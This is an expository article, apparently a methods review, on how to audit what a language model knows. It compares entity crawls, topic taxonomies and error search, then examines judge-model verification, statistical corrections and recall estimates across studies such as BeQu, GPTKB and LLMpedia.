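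The taxonomy may have done better mainly because it started 25 conversations instead of one. Each taxonomy yielded about 0.24 or 0.25 per topic, slightly less than the 0.28 from one "What else?" conversation about the whole subject, so a narrow topic was no more productive than a broad one. Yang and colleagues did not test 25 separate "What else?" conversations, so it isn't clear how much dividing the subject into topics helped. It probably helped somewhat, since separate conversations about the same broad subject would tend to repeat the best-known facts.

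The yields also don't suggest that 25 topics were enough. Each additional topic produced almost as many new statements as the ones before it, when the number should have fallen if the topics had begun to exhaust the subject. This assumes that the program recognised when two topics had produced the same fact in different words. Recognising such duplicates is a problem for the checking stage.

With a budget below about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments companies use to bill for a model), 20 personas produced more statements for the money than any taxonomy. With a larger budget, the 25-topic taxonomy produced more. A developer could use personas to look briefly at many subjects, then run a wide taxonomy on the few that seem worrying.

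The program ends a run when any one of four conditions holds:

- the latest turn adds less than 1% to the statements already collected
- less than 10% of the turn's output is new
- the turn produces fewer than three new statements
- the run has reached 15 turns.

For example, suppose the program has collected 500 statements and the next turn returns 40, of which 4 are new. The program stops because 4 is less than 1% of 500, even though the turn passes the other tests. The 1% rule becomes stricter as the list grows. With 3,000 statements, the program would stop after a turn that added 25. The model might still be producing new facts at a steady rate, so meeting a stopping rule is weak evidence that a list is complete.

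### Searching for errors

Crawls and taxonomies are both used to find out what the model can state. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces stochastic error ascent (SEA), which instead tries to find as many of the model's errors as possible within a fixed budget. SEA needs an external knowledge base to supply the correct answers, and the paper uses the English Wikipedia, with 7.1 million pages and 28.8 million paragraphs.

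The program begins with 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o turns each paragraph into multiple-choice questions and rephrases them, because a model may fail on one wording and not on another. The tested model answers 25 questions for each paragraph. When it gets more than half of them wrong, the program looks for similar paragraphs elsewhere in Wikipedia. It picks 40 of the paragraphs it finds for the next round. The program also tracks which paragraphs each failed one led to, and if those turn out to be easy for the model, it stops using the failed paragraph to find new ones. Twenty rounds amount to 20,000 questions.

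Mistakes do seem to cluster by subject. When Song and colleagues chose paragraphs at random instead of using the search, the error rate hardly rose from round to round. They also compared SEA with AutoBencher, which builds difficult tests from Wikipedia pages on a given topic. Across the tested models, SEA's questions produced an average error rate of 38%, compared with 30% for the same number of AutoBencher questions.

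They also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a model invents the tasks without an outside source. That figure is less informative because they counted failed paragraphs for SEA and failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery. The comparison still suggests that using a model that works only from its own knowledge is an expensive way to find another model's mistakes.

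Testing GPT-4o cost about $41, of which $33 paid for writing the questions. Five students checked 1,000 questions against the source paragraphs and found the right answer there every time. SEA is designed to move towards subjects on which the model does badly, so its 38% is not an estimate of how often these models are wrong about Wikipedia in general. A developer should use the result to find weak areas.

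### What each method takes for granted

Suppose a company is preparing an assistant for beekeepers and wants to find out what its model can produce about beekeeping. A crawl has to start from a named entity, which "beekeeping" isn't, so it might start from Lorenzo Langstroth, who patented a hive with movable frames. From him it could reach other inventors, manufacturers, books and towns. It might well find a forgotten beekeeper whom no tester would have listed. But it would be unlikely to cover what bees eat in autumn, because that is a general topic. A crawl assumes that the relevant knowledge is tied to named things, and that each of them will appear in the model's answer to a question about another.

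An error search would start from Wikipedia's paragraphs on beekeeping. If the model answered questions about hives correctly but confused the dates of old beekeeping laws, the program would go on to ask mostly about legal history. The company would learn a lot about the model's mistakes but little about how much it knows. The method assumes that the outside text is correct and covers the subject, and that errors lie near other errors. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on the paragraphs it starts with.

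An error search can't reveal knowledge that its reference source lacks, and a model may have a lot of such knowledge. Hu and colleagues searched Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, for 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, and 36.8% were missing. A crawl can find such entities because it doesn't need a reference source to generate questions.

The choice of method should depend on the type of risk. An error search suits the pharmacists' assistant, which could make false statements about drugs. It is a poor fit for hazardous science, where accurate answers are the danger. A crawl is the obvious choice for personal data, since people have names it can follow. A taxonomy suits subjects made up of principles and methods, but it relies on the model to outline the whole subject.

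### When the model draws the map

GPT-4.1's attempt to outline all of its knowledge is a reason to doubt that assumption. To organise the database in GPTKB v1.5, the model first wrote a general classification without seeing the statements the crawl had collected. This classification favoured science and engineering, as Ghosh and colleagues describe. Engineering, mathematics, technology and science were each a main branch, alongside the humanities and the arts. But in a random sample of 1,000 entities from the database, about 84% belonged under humanities (60.0%) or arts (23.8%), and 5.5% belonged under the four technical branches combined.

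The classification did little harm here, because the program used it only to sort what it had already collected. Classification would matter much more in a taxonomy audit, where the outline determines the questions. The program of Yang and colleagues divides every category into the same number of topics. If it split its questions equally among these six branches, two-thirds would go to the four that held 5.5% of the sampled entities.

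Ghosh and colleagues go too far in interpreting the mismatch as a sign of a critical gap in the model's knowledge. The crawl follows names, and the arts and humanities are full of named people, films and songs, whereas much of mathematics consists of methods and results that the crawl would pass over. Mathematics made up 0.0% of the sample, yet GPT-4.1 clearly knows some. The sample misrepresents the model's knowledge, and the classification is a poor guide even to what the crawl could find.

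Suppose a taxonomy program asks a model to divide beekeeping into exactly three categories, and the model lists bee biology, hive management and honey production. It then divides bee biology into anatomy, the life cycle and behaviour; hive management into inspections, swarm control and diseases; and honey production into extraction, storage and sale. The program questions the model on all nine topics until it meets its stopping rule on each. The results look thorough even though the program never asked which plants bees feed on.

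The auditor could discover this by comparing the nine topics with a beekeeping association's syllabus. Most of the syllabus matches one of the topics, but a unit on forage plants does not. When the auditor adds forage plants as a tenth topic, the model states that ivy feeds bees in autumn and that honey from oilseed rape sets hard very quickly. The model could have stated both facts from the start. One or two facts about forage plants might have come up under honey extraction, but the program would probably have missed most of them.

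Asking for more categories would make such an omission less likely, but it wouldn't reveal whether one remained. Relying on the model to check its own outline isn't safe either, because self-criticism added little in the test on Llama. Another model might include the missing branch, or it might have been trained on similar texts and omit the same one.

A syllabus can also omit topics that the model may know about. A British course, for example, might leave out the stingless bees that people keep in Mexico. The auditor should therefore combine the syllabus with the model's own outline and record where each topic came from. If the syllabus topics produce many statements that the model's outline missed, that outline covered the model's knowledge poorly, and both sources may have missed other topics.

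### What an audit should require of its questions

An auditor should first declare the audit's scope. "Beekeeping" could mean keeping two hives in a garden or running a commercial honey business, and it could cover one country or the whole world. Unless the auditor settles this first, nobody can say whether a missing topic is a fault in the audit. The auditor should also state any restriction that comes from the method. If a crawl uses only questions about named entities, it covers only the model's knowledge of named entities, even if the developer describes it as a survey of all the model's knowledge.

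Some of the topics must come from outside the model. Syllabuses, professional examinations and textbook contents pages are good sources for established subjects. For a product already in use, customers' questions would show what matters to them. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses a fixed outside list of 10,000 entities and asks the model for all the facts it can give about each. The model can't leave a subject off the list, but the open-ended questions let it mention facts that nobody anticipated. The audit won't ask about subjects outside the list, so a developer would still want a crawl or a taxonomy as well.

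Each topic needs questions in several wordings. When Yang and colleagues changed two phrases in their taxonomy prompts, for example replacing "subject matter expert" with "domain specialist", the model returned 6.3% more statements. The total changed little, but the statements themselves may have differed. Even identical wording can give different results. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, and it returned about 21 statements in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32.

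The auditor should also ask about a relationship from both sides, because the problem with Oasis and the Boardwalk affects facts about people too. In the GPT-4.1 database, only 16% of statements about marriages appear in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages recorded for only one partner and asked GPT-4.1 about the other partner. It named the right spouse 9% of the time.

Asking questions in only one language leaves out a disproportionate amount of the material. GPT-4.1 answered English prompts mostly in English, and about 91.5% of the database is in English. When a chain of links led from an English entry to one in another language, it returned to English only 22.6% of the time, and less than 10% of the time for Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. Ghosh and colleagues infer that much of the model's other knowledge sits in separate clusters for each language, in which case a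 crawl that starts in English would reach only the edges of those clusters. Translating the prompts is the natural remedy, but it can be expensive. The Babylon crawls in ten languages averaged more than twice as many entities as the English ones, and three never finished.

The auditor should fix the budget in advance, as a number of questions, an amount of money or a time limit. The budget should be the same for every model in a comparison, because otherwise the model that ran longest may appear to know most. The auditor should reserve part of it for outside topics, repeated questions and other languages, or the first crawl will use it all. Fixing the budget early also removes the temptation to stop when the results look good. If the budget runs out while names or topics are still waiting, the auditor should publish a list of them so that readers can see what the program never asked about.

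## How are the model's statements checked?

An extraction program collects repeats, padding, side issues and mistakes along with the facts. Sorting them takes four separate decisions about each statement: whether it duplicates another, whether it is a claim that anyone could check, whether it belongs to the subject of the audit, and whether it is true. Suppose an audit of beekeeping knowledge returns five statements:

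- Ivy feeds bees in autumn.
- Late in the year, bees collect food from ivy.
- Beekeeping is a rewarding hobby.
- Lorenzo Langstroth was a clergyman.
- Honey from oilseed rape stays liquid for years.

The two statements about ivy make the same claim, so they should count once. Nobody can check whether a hobby is rewarding. Langstroth was a clergyman, but an auditor could reasonably drop that as irrelevant to keeping bees. The statement about oilseed rape is relevant and checkable, but it is false, because this honey sets hard very quickly. Removing only the duplicate would leave four statements. Removing the vague and irrelevant ones as well would leave two, of which only the one about ivy is true.

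### Removing duplicates

Yang and colleagues use a three-stage filter, and two of the stages deal with duplicates. An embedding model first turns each statement into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It merges the two statements if the similarity is above 0.92 and keeps both if it is below 0.70. If the similarity is between those values, a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, decides whether both statements describe the same core fact.

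The program uses a judge because statements with similar wording can have opposite meanings, as in "these drugs are safe together" and "these drugs are not safe together." But it never sends the judge pairs that score above 0.92, so it could delete one of two contradictory statements without anyone noticing. For a pharmacists' assistant, the auditor should send those pairs to the judge too.

The filter can also count one fact several times, because the judge is instructed to keep both statements when one gives more detail than the other. For example, "Langstroth patented a hive" and "Langstroth patented a hive in 1852" would count as two.

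The program that removes duplicate statements probably missed many of them. It shortened the Llama models' lists by only 2.9% on average, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that their questions produced varied answers. But it also found little overlap between the lists from the two Qwen versions, or among those from three small models by different developers. These three models produced 8,994 valid statements about deep learning (2,674, 3,405 and 2,915), and 8,919 remained after the program merged the lists, so it found only 75 matches. Three models trained on much the same public material are unlikely to agree on less than 1% of what they state about a textbook subject.

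The researchers varied the two thresholds slightly, and the results hardly changed because few pairs fall in the middle range. The exact cut-offs therefore don't matter much, but this test doesn't show how many rewordings score below 0.65, the lowest threshold they tried. The totals are probably too high as a result, though comparisons between models under the same rules should be less affected.

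### A pass rate under the name of accuracy

In the third stage, which Yang and colleagues call a domain relevance audit, the judge accepts or rejects each remaining statement. It should accept a complete, technically precise statement of a fact, a principle or a method. It should reject comments such as "This is important" and generic remarks, even true ones such as "Deep learning uses optimizers".

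This stage combines three of the four decisions, since the instructions also require the statement to be correct. But the judge has no search results or reference text to check against, and it may have learned the same mistakes as the model under test.

Yang and colleagues define "accuracy" as the share of distinct statements that pass this stage. For Llama-3.1-405B on deep learning, the program collected 4,353 statements, reduced them to 4,234 by removing duplicates, and accepted 3,589, an accuracy of 84.8%. The average over three subjects was 87.7%. This is only the rate at which statements passed the relevance audit, though most readers would take it to be the share that were true. True but generic remarks lower a model's score, and plausible falsehoods may raise it if they are stated in precise language.

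To test the judge, machine learning researchers read 96 statements without seeing its verdicts. They considered 47 of the 48 accepted statements valid, along with 9 of the 48 rejected ones. They therefore agreed with the judge on 86 of the 96 statements (89.6%), and in 9 of the 10 disagreements the judge had rejected a statement they considered valid.

Yang and colleagues also report a factual error rate of 0% among the 56 statements that the researchers considered valid. The rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because a statement had to be correct to count as valid, and the researchers would have put any they recognised as false in the invalid group. A more useful result is that the researchers, who work in the field, could confirm about 45 of the 56, or about four-fifths, as correct. They called the other 11 "niche but plausible", having merely found nothing wrong with them.

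Even if the test could have detected errors, 56 statements would be a small sample. If it found no errors in a random sample of that size, the full list could still have an error rate of about 5%, at 95% confidence.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An auditor can use a human check like this to correct the pass rate. For the 405B model, the judge accepted 87.7% of the distinct statements and rejected 12.3%. If 47 in 48 of the accepted statements and 9 in 48 of the rejected ones are valid, the valid share of the whole list is

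0.877 × 47/48 + 0.123 × 9/48 ≈ 0.859 + 0.023 ≈ 0.88.

The correction is tiny here because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. It matters more when the judge rejects many statements. For the coding version of Qwen on probabilistic methods, the judge accepted 60.1%, and the correction raises this to about 66%.

The calculation works only if the 96 statements are representative of the list. They came from four subjects, one of which, transformer architecture, did not contribute to the 87.7%. The judge also did better on some subjects than on others, wrongly rejecting 1 in 12 of the discarded statements about machine learning systems but 3 in 12 of those about probabilistic methods. Both rates are also uncertain because each group had only 48 statements. If both were at the low or the high end of their 95% intervals, the corrected figure would be about 79% or 91%.

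Some auditors may instead start with statements that people have already labelled correct or incorrect, then see what the judge does with them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for this case. It uses the judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, which is the share of correct statements it accepts, and its specificity, *q*₀, which is the share of incorrect statements it rejects. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, if θ is the true share of correct statements, the judge will accept a share

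*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

This adds the correct statements that the judge recognises to the incorrect ones it lets through. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct statements and 30% of incorrect ones. If it accepts 60% of the statements in a list, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5, so half of the list is correct.

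This formula gives an impossible result, about 105%, if the sensitivity (47/56) and specificity (39/40) are calculated directly from the counts for the 96 statements. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected statements, but in the full list the judge accepted seven times as many as it rejected, so the sample exaggerates how often the judge rejects valid statements. The weighted sum above avoids this problem because it weights each group by its actual share of the full list.

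*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula can make an estimate less accurate when the judge is poor. If the judge does little better than guessing, the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the inputs. With a denominator of 0.1, an error of two percentage points in the numerator becomes an error of twenty points in the result. The paper also warns against using one human-labelled sample to correct the results of several models. A judge may accept false statements more often when they are in one model's style than in another's, so an auditor comparing two models should have people label statements from both.

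### BeQu: checking statements against a reference text

Correcting the judge's errors doesn't give it evidence about whether a statement is true. Giordano and Razniewski supply such evidence in BeQu, the benchmark they present in *Beyond Questions*. BeQu's 10,000 entities come from a random sample of Wikipedia articles. In September and October 2026, they gave twenty models the GPTKB prompt for 500 of these entities and ran the test five times.

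For each entity, the researchers collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. To estimate precision, a program takes a statement from the tested model and finds the ten passages, each no longer than 500 characters, that seem closest to it. A judge model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, then classifies the statement as supported by the passages, contradicted by them or left open. To estimate recall, another model extracts statements from the reference texts, and the judge classifies each one by whether the tested model's list supports it. The researchers checked 1,000 statements per model for each measure. The whole study cost about $705.

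Giordano and Razniewski chose Gemma from seven candidates because it agreed most often with human labels. But it agreed on only 83% of 200 statements, so about one verdict in six is open to dispute. The table shows the results for seven of the twenty models.

| Model | Supported (precision) | Left open | Contradicted | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 28.2% | 4.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 26.3% | 2.8% | 25.0% |
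| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 56.7% | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 36.0% | 5.8% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.7% | 70.3% | 8.0% | 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5% | 37.3% | 18.2% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4 had the best balance of precision and recall, although its lead over the two Gemini models was too small to be reliable. No model reached 35% recall, the measure that matters most to users who rely on open answers.

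Gemini 3 Flash has much lower precision than GPT-5.4 because the reference texts neither confirmed nor contradicted a larger share of its statements. The share they contradicted was about the same for both models. Flash produced more than twice as many statements per entity, so it may have gone into details that the reference texts don't cover. It may also have invented details that no text could contradict, and the table can't distinguish between these explanations.

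A statement marked "unsupported" may still be true, partly because the reference texts are incomplete. For 100 entities, Giordano and Razniewski extended the collection from 20 web documents to as many as 200. The 20 documents contained 55% of the information found in 50, and 41% of that found in 200. A statement unsupported by the smaller collection might therefore have been supported by the larger one.

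The judge can also miss support in the collection, because it is given only ten short passages. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata. The passages mentioned only Kolkata, so the judge left the statement undecided.

Giordano and Razniewski argue that the ranking of the models is still sound because every model is compared with the same texts. This argument is more convincing for recall than for precision. A small reference collection lowers measured precision more for a model that states obscure facts than for one that states only the best-known facts.

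The choice of judge may matter as much as the choice of texts. In earlier runs with Llama 4 Scout as the judge, GPT-5.4's recall was at least 34% at every level of entity popularity, compared with 26.4% in the main test. Other settings may have differed too, and Giordano and Razniewski warn against comparing the two sets of scores.

The prompt and the reasoning setting also change the results. When GPT-5.4 had to choose from a fixed list of relations, its precision rose from 54.9% to 77.3% and its recall fell from 24.6% to 11.7%. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more reasoning effort had the opposite effect, raising its recall from 17.2% to 30.6% and lowering its precision from 70.8% to 54.2%. An audit should therefore report precision for a particular model, prompt and setting.

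BeQu also includes 100 invented entities, such as the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events. This test needs no reference texts, because the right answer is always an empty list. GPT-5.4 produced 213 statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout produced 617 about 91. An auditor could mix a few invented names into any extraction run to find out how readily the model makes up statements. This matters most for a crawl, which could follow one invented name to others and collect false statements about each.

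### How accurate are 100 million statements?

Ghosh and colleagues checked samples of the statements in GPTKB v1.5, the database that a crawl extracted from GPT-4.1, because it has 6.1 million entities, too many to build a reference collection for each. They took 100 statements from each round of the crawl after the first and entered the subject and object of each into a search engine. A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, read excerpts from the top five results and labelled the statement true, plausible or false. It labelled 75% of the statements true and another 5.5% plausible.

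These labels have no category for statements that the excerpts do not address. The judge had to label such a statement plausible or false, so the remaining 19.5% may include true statements that five short excerpts did not cover.

To classify the database's mistakes, Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 statements that they could not verify by hand. In 32, the model gave the wrong object for the relation. The database lists William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district that he never served. Another nine statements had obscure, ambiguous or non-existent subjects. The last nine had nonsensical relations, probably because the program had merged relation names that did not belong together. For example, the database gives the television series *Connections* a "method" that is actually its catalogue number in a film database. An audit that blamed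 the model for all 50 would count some of the program's mistakes against it.

Accuracy did not fall as the crawl moved away from its starting point, even though fewer and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's knowledge extends well into obscure subjects. That is a reasonable reading, because the judge marked a statement true only when it had some support from the web.

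The paper's comparison of subjects is less convincing. Accuracy ranged from 75.7% for locations to 67.5% for sports. For politics, the judge labelled 72.7% of statements true, 27.3% false and none plausible, which the paper attributes to the polarised nature of political discourse. But 8 and 3 out of 11 round to these percentages. If the sample was that small, the lack of plausible statements could be due to chance.

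GPTKB 2.0, the next version of the database, did much better. Hu and colleagues report that people checked 200 of its statements, which came from GPT-5.1, and found 94.5% true and 2.0% false. A judge model with web search labelled 92.8% of another 1,000 true. Part of the improvement may come from a change in the checking rather than from GPT-5.1 being more accurate than GPT-4.1, because the judges in the later study also saw a short description of each subject. In a separate test without the descriptions, the judge model labelled only 80% true. The older database has no such descriptions, so some of its apparent errors may be correct statements about something else with the same name, such as the film *Munich* instead of the city.

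### Contradictions within the list

An auditor can find some errors without any outside source by comparing the statements with each other. If Anna's entry names Ben as her husband, Ben's entry should name Anna as his wife. In GPTKB v1.5, even the most complete relation of this kind, between siblings, appears in both directions only 23% of the time. A missing statement is not a contradiction, but when Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 about missing spouses, it returned nothing for only 13%. More than three-quarters of the total were wrong answers, which they count as hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model made up. A few of these may be real former spouses, since people can marry more than once.

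More than 4,000 statements about family relationships mix fictional characters with real people. For example, the database treats Alexander Hamilton in the play *Hamilton* as a character but his wife Eliza as a real person. Under "children", some entries give names and others give a number. The program again caused some of the problems, for example by merging "founder" with "founder of", so that companies appear to have founded their founders.

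An auditor can run consistency checks on the whole database instead of a sample, but agreement between statements is weak evidence that they are true. A model that has learned a false birth date may repeat it in every statement that mentions it. Consistency checks also don't catch facts that have gone out of date. GPT-4.1's knowledge largely stops in June 2024, so a correct statement about who holds an office may have become false since then. The auditor should decide whether statements must be true today or only when the model's training data ends, and apply the same date to every model in a comparison.

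### The search for sensitive personal data

Ghosh and colleagues also searched GPTKB v1.5 for personal information, using relation names that contained words such as "religion", "address" and "income". The search found a religion for 81,675 people, an ethnicity for 49,799, a sexual orientation for 4,594, a disability for 1,273 and a net worth for 2,253. It found almost no contact details and no incomes.

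They conclude that the database contains virtually no sensitive content. The personal attributes mostly belonged to people known for them, such as bishops, Paralympic athletes and gay rights activists. They also found nothing concerning in the entries for children under ten.

This conclusion is stronger than the search supports. The researchers looked at the names of relations, so they could have missed an illness listed under "notable for" or a home town listed under "residence". Disability is the only health topic their categories cover. Even a statement about a public figure's sexual orientation could be harmful, since it may be false. If these statements have the same error rate as the rest of the database, about 900 of the 4,594 are wrong.

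A model may also decline to list facts about people when an auditor asks an open question. In BeQu, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that safety training may be the reason. If so, a more specific question might get an answer, and a database without private data would be weak evidence that the model holds none.

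Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis offers no formal guarantee of privacy and differs from research that attacks models to extract private data. A developer who needs to know whether a model reveals private data should search the objects of the statements as well as the relations, include medical terms, and question the model directly about a sample of private individuals.

### What the checks should include

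The auditor should report the results of the four decisions separately, starting with the number of raw statements. The program should keep the original wording of every statement it merges, so someone can undo a bad merge. The judge should come from a different developer than the model under test, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

To check whether a statement is true, the judge needs evidence and three possible answers: supported, contradicted and unsettled. The auditor should publish all three shares, because combining two of them can greatly change the result. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles and checked claims from a random sample of 1,000. Wikipedia covered 567 of the sampled subjects. It supported 68.4% of the claims about them, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The paper reports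 a "true rate" of 68.4% and a "precision" of 97.1%, which ignores unsettled claims. BeQu counts unsettled claims against the model, so its precision corresponds to *LLMpedia*'s true rate.

People should then label a random sample of the statements the judge accepted and another of those it rejected, checking each against sources instead of relying on their general impression. The sample size depends on the decision. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted statements are false, an auditor needs to find no errors in a random sample of about 300 of them. This would be excessive for a list of films, but it is a modest requirement for statements about drug interactions. For those, the auditor should draw a separate sample for each group of drugs whose interactions could cause serious harm.

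The auditor can also test the judge by secretly adding statements with known answers, including plausible falsehoods, to its queue. A judge can be too harsh as well as too lenient. In *LLMpedia*, a human annotator reviewed 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, and found only 24 contradicted claims in the whole sample, so at least nine of the judge's 33 "contradicted" verdicts were wrong.

### Claims that no public source can settle

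Claims about obscure subjects are harder to check. In the *LLMpedia* crawl, Wikipedia neither confirmed nor contradicted 4% of the claims about subjects one step from the starting name, though this figure comes from only ten articles. At six steps, the share was 43%. The share of claims that Wikipedia contradicted never rose above 2%. For 433 sampled subjects missing from Wikipedia, *LLMpedia* used 133 selected websites instead, including government and academic ones. These had usable material on 311 of the subjects, but that material neither confirmed nor contradicted 41.8% of the claims.

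Saeed and Razniewski infer that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that the available sources don't cover what it knows. The low rate of contradiction doesn't establish this. Pages that contradict a false claim are easy to find if it is about a famous person, but may not exist if it is about a village priest. Anything a model states about the Valdora Strait would count as unsettled, since nobody has published a denial.

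Developers can check claims against the training text, which outsiders don't have. If a claim appears there, the model probably learned it rather than made it up, although the text itself might be wrong. For other claims, the auditor might have to visit an archive or contact the person concerned, which is worthwhile only if the answer could change the release decision. The report should list the rest as unsettled, and the auditor shouldn't assume that they are true as often as the claims that were easy to check.

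Hazardous claims may be impossible to settle in public even if the evidence exists. Looking them up in a commercial search engine would leak them, and a judge model might refuse to assess them. Experts cleared by the responsible authority need to check them against sources on a secure system. At least two experts should assess each claim independently, so the auditor can report how often they agree. Some claims about a dangerous procedure could be settled only by trying it. Nobody should do that for an audit, so the developer would have to treat such a claim as true if it is credible.

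The experts should also read a sample of the statements the filter rejected. In the human check by Yang and colleagues, nearly 19% of rejected statements were valid. Their filter also rejects fragments of advice, such as "You should clip gradients during training", because these don't describe a complete procedure. That may be sensible in a survey of machine learning, but in a survey of dangerous laboratory work, a short practical tip could be what a beginner lacks.

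## How much of a model's knowledge does an audit find?

An auditor can check every statement extracted from a model and still not know how many are missing, because nobody has a complete record of the model's knowledge to compare them with. Researchers have tried to work out what is missing by questioning a model until nothing new appears, comparing results from several runs or models, using how often extracted statements repeat to estimate how many remain unseen, and examining the model's internal activity.

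### When the questions run dry

Saturation shows only that one way of asking has stopped producing new statements. The 25-topic taxonomy got about twenty times as much from Llama-3.1-405B as asking only "What else?" did. An auditor who used only the "What else?" prompt would have seen the list stop growing and might have concluded that there was little left to extract.

Yang and colleagues set out to measure a model's "extractable knowledge frontier", which they define as the set of all distinct, valid statements that a fixed procedure would obtain from the model with an unlimited budget. They add that the frontier depends on the procedure and is not a fixed property of the model.

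The runs probably stopped well before exhausting the models' knowledge. A model with little left to extract should mostly repeat itself, but the program discarded only 2.9% of the Llama statements as duplicates. In the comparison of the two Qwen versions, the runs reached the maximum of fifteen turns, so the turn limit seems to have ended them. But the duplicate rate may also be low because the program missed rewordings, and a program that counts rewordings as new statements can't detect when a model has nothing new to add.

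### Ten crawls of ancient Babylon

Giordano and Razniewski's ten Babylon crawls of GPT-4.1-mini give a clearer test because all of them ended on their own. Each crawl used the same prompts, the same starting name and a temperature of zero (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). The crawls averaged 11,671 statements each but together contained 53,320 different ones, so the average crawl held only about 22% of the combined total. Only 1,160 statements appeared in all ten.

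These counts treat any difference in wording as a difference in content, so "Marduk" and "God Marduk" are two entities. Giordano and Razniewski therefore also counted close matches, which are pairs of names with an embedding similarity of at least 0.95. They then changed one setting at a time. The table compares the entities from pairs of runs.

| What changed between runs | Average number of entities | Exact overlap | Entities with a close match in the other run |
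|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Starting name | 1,683 | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature of 1 instead of 0 | 1,706 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model (three that finished) | 1,122 | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language | 3,896 | 0.01 | 21.8% |

The exact overlap is the number of entities that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either. For lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.33 means that about half of one run's entities appear in the other. For example, two lists of 1,000 that share 500 entities contain 1,500 different entities, and 500 divided by 1,500 is 0.33. Giordano and Razniewski incorrectly take 0.33 to mean that about a third of one run's entities appear in another.

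Changing the starting name or raising the temperature made no more difference than running the crawl again. An auditor with limited resources should therefore use them for repeated runs and other languages. Crawls in different languages ranged from 412 entities in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, where the crawl was unfinished. Machine translation into English raised the share of close matches only to 28.1%, and some of the remaining mismatch may come from the translation.

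The crawl magnifies small differences between runs. The number of statements about King Hammurabi ranged from 14 to 40, and each missing statement can cut off everything the program would have reached through it. King Tushratta appeared in the first run but not the second, because none of the three entries that had led to him came up again. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, appeared in only two of the ten runs, but the model gave the same seven statements about it both times. The model probably could have given them in the other eight runs if the program had reached the name.

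Results for obscure subjects varied most between runs. The exact overlap was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of the entities and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata. This is a problem for anyone who chose extraction to cover the obscure knowledge that benchmarks leave out, because a single run is least dependable there.

To get a more stable database, Giordano and Razniewski kept the 12,738 statements that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. An auditor looking for dangerous or private information should instead keep every statement, because a fact that came up once could come up again for a user. The number of runs in which a statement appeared could help the auditor decide what to check first. The study did not test accuracy, so it isn't clear how many of the one-off statements are rare knowledge and how many are inventions.

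### Recall as a share of pooled lists

Yang and colleagues measure recall against the list pooled from all the models in a comparison. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The last column gives each row's total.

| Subject | 8B | 70B | 405B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 25.8% | 39.4% | 37.8% | 103.0% |
| Machine learning systems | 25.5% | 36.4% | 42.2% | 104.1% |
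| Probabilistic methods | 30.5% | 34.9% | 37.1% | 102.5% |
| Average | 27.3% | 36.9% | 39.0% | 103.2% |

The paper calls the increase in recall with model size a "Knowledge Scaling Law". The increase is modest, as the largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest but 1.4 times the recall. On deep learning, the 70B model did better than the 405B model. A second table, in the paper's appendix, puts the 405B model ahead on every subject, but the appendix's statement counts are consistent with the figures above.

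The sums show that the models' lists had little in common. The lists' shares of the pool would add up to 300% if all three were identical and to 100% if they had nothing in common. For deep learning, the sum is 103.0%. Each statement on more than one list adds at least one extra copy to the sum, so any two lists can share at most 3% of the pool, or about 290 of some 9,500 statements. The 70B and 405B models each produced more than 3,500 statements, so at least nine-tenths of each model's list did not match anything on the other's.

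This calculation would be wrong if the program credited each shared statement to only one model, but then the shares would always add up to 100%, and they don't. The appendix also confirms that each model's whole list counts. In the comparison of three small models from different developers, for example, the smallest Llama has 2,674 of the 8,919 statements in the pool, which matches the 30.0% that the paper reports.

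Because the lists overlap so little, a model's recall is almost the same as its share of their total length. An auditor can learn from recall roughly how many statements each model produced before its run ended, but little else.

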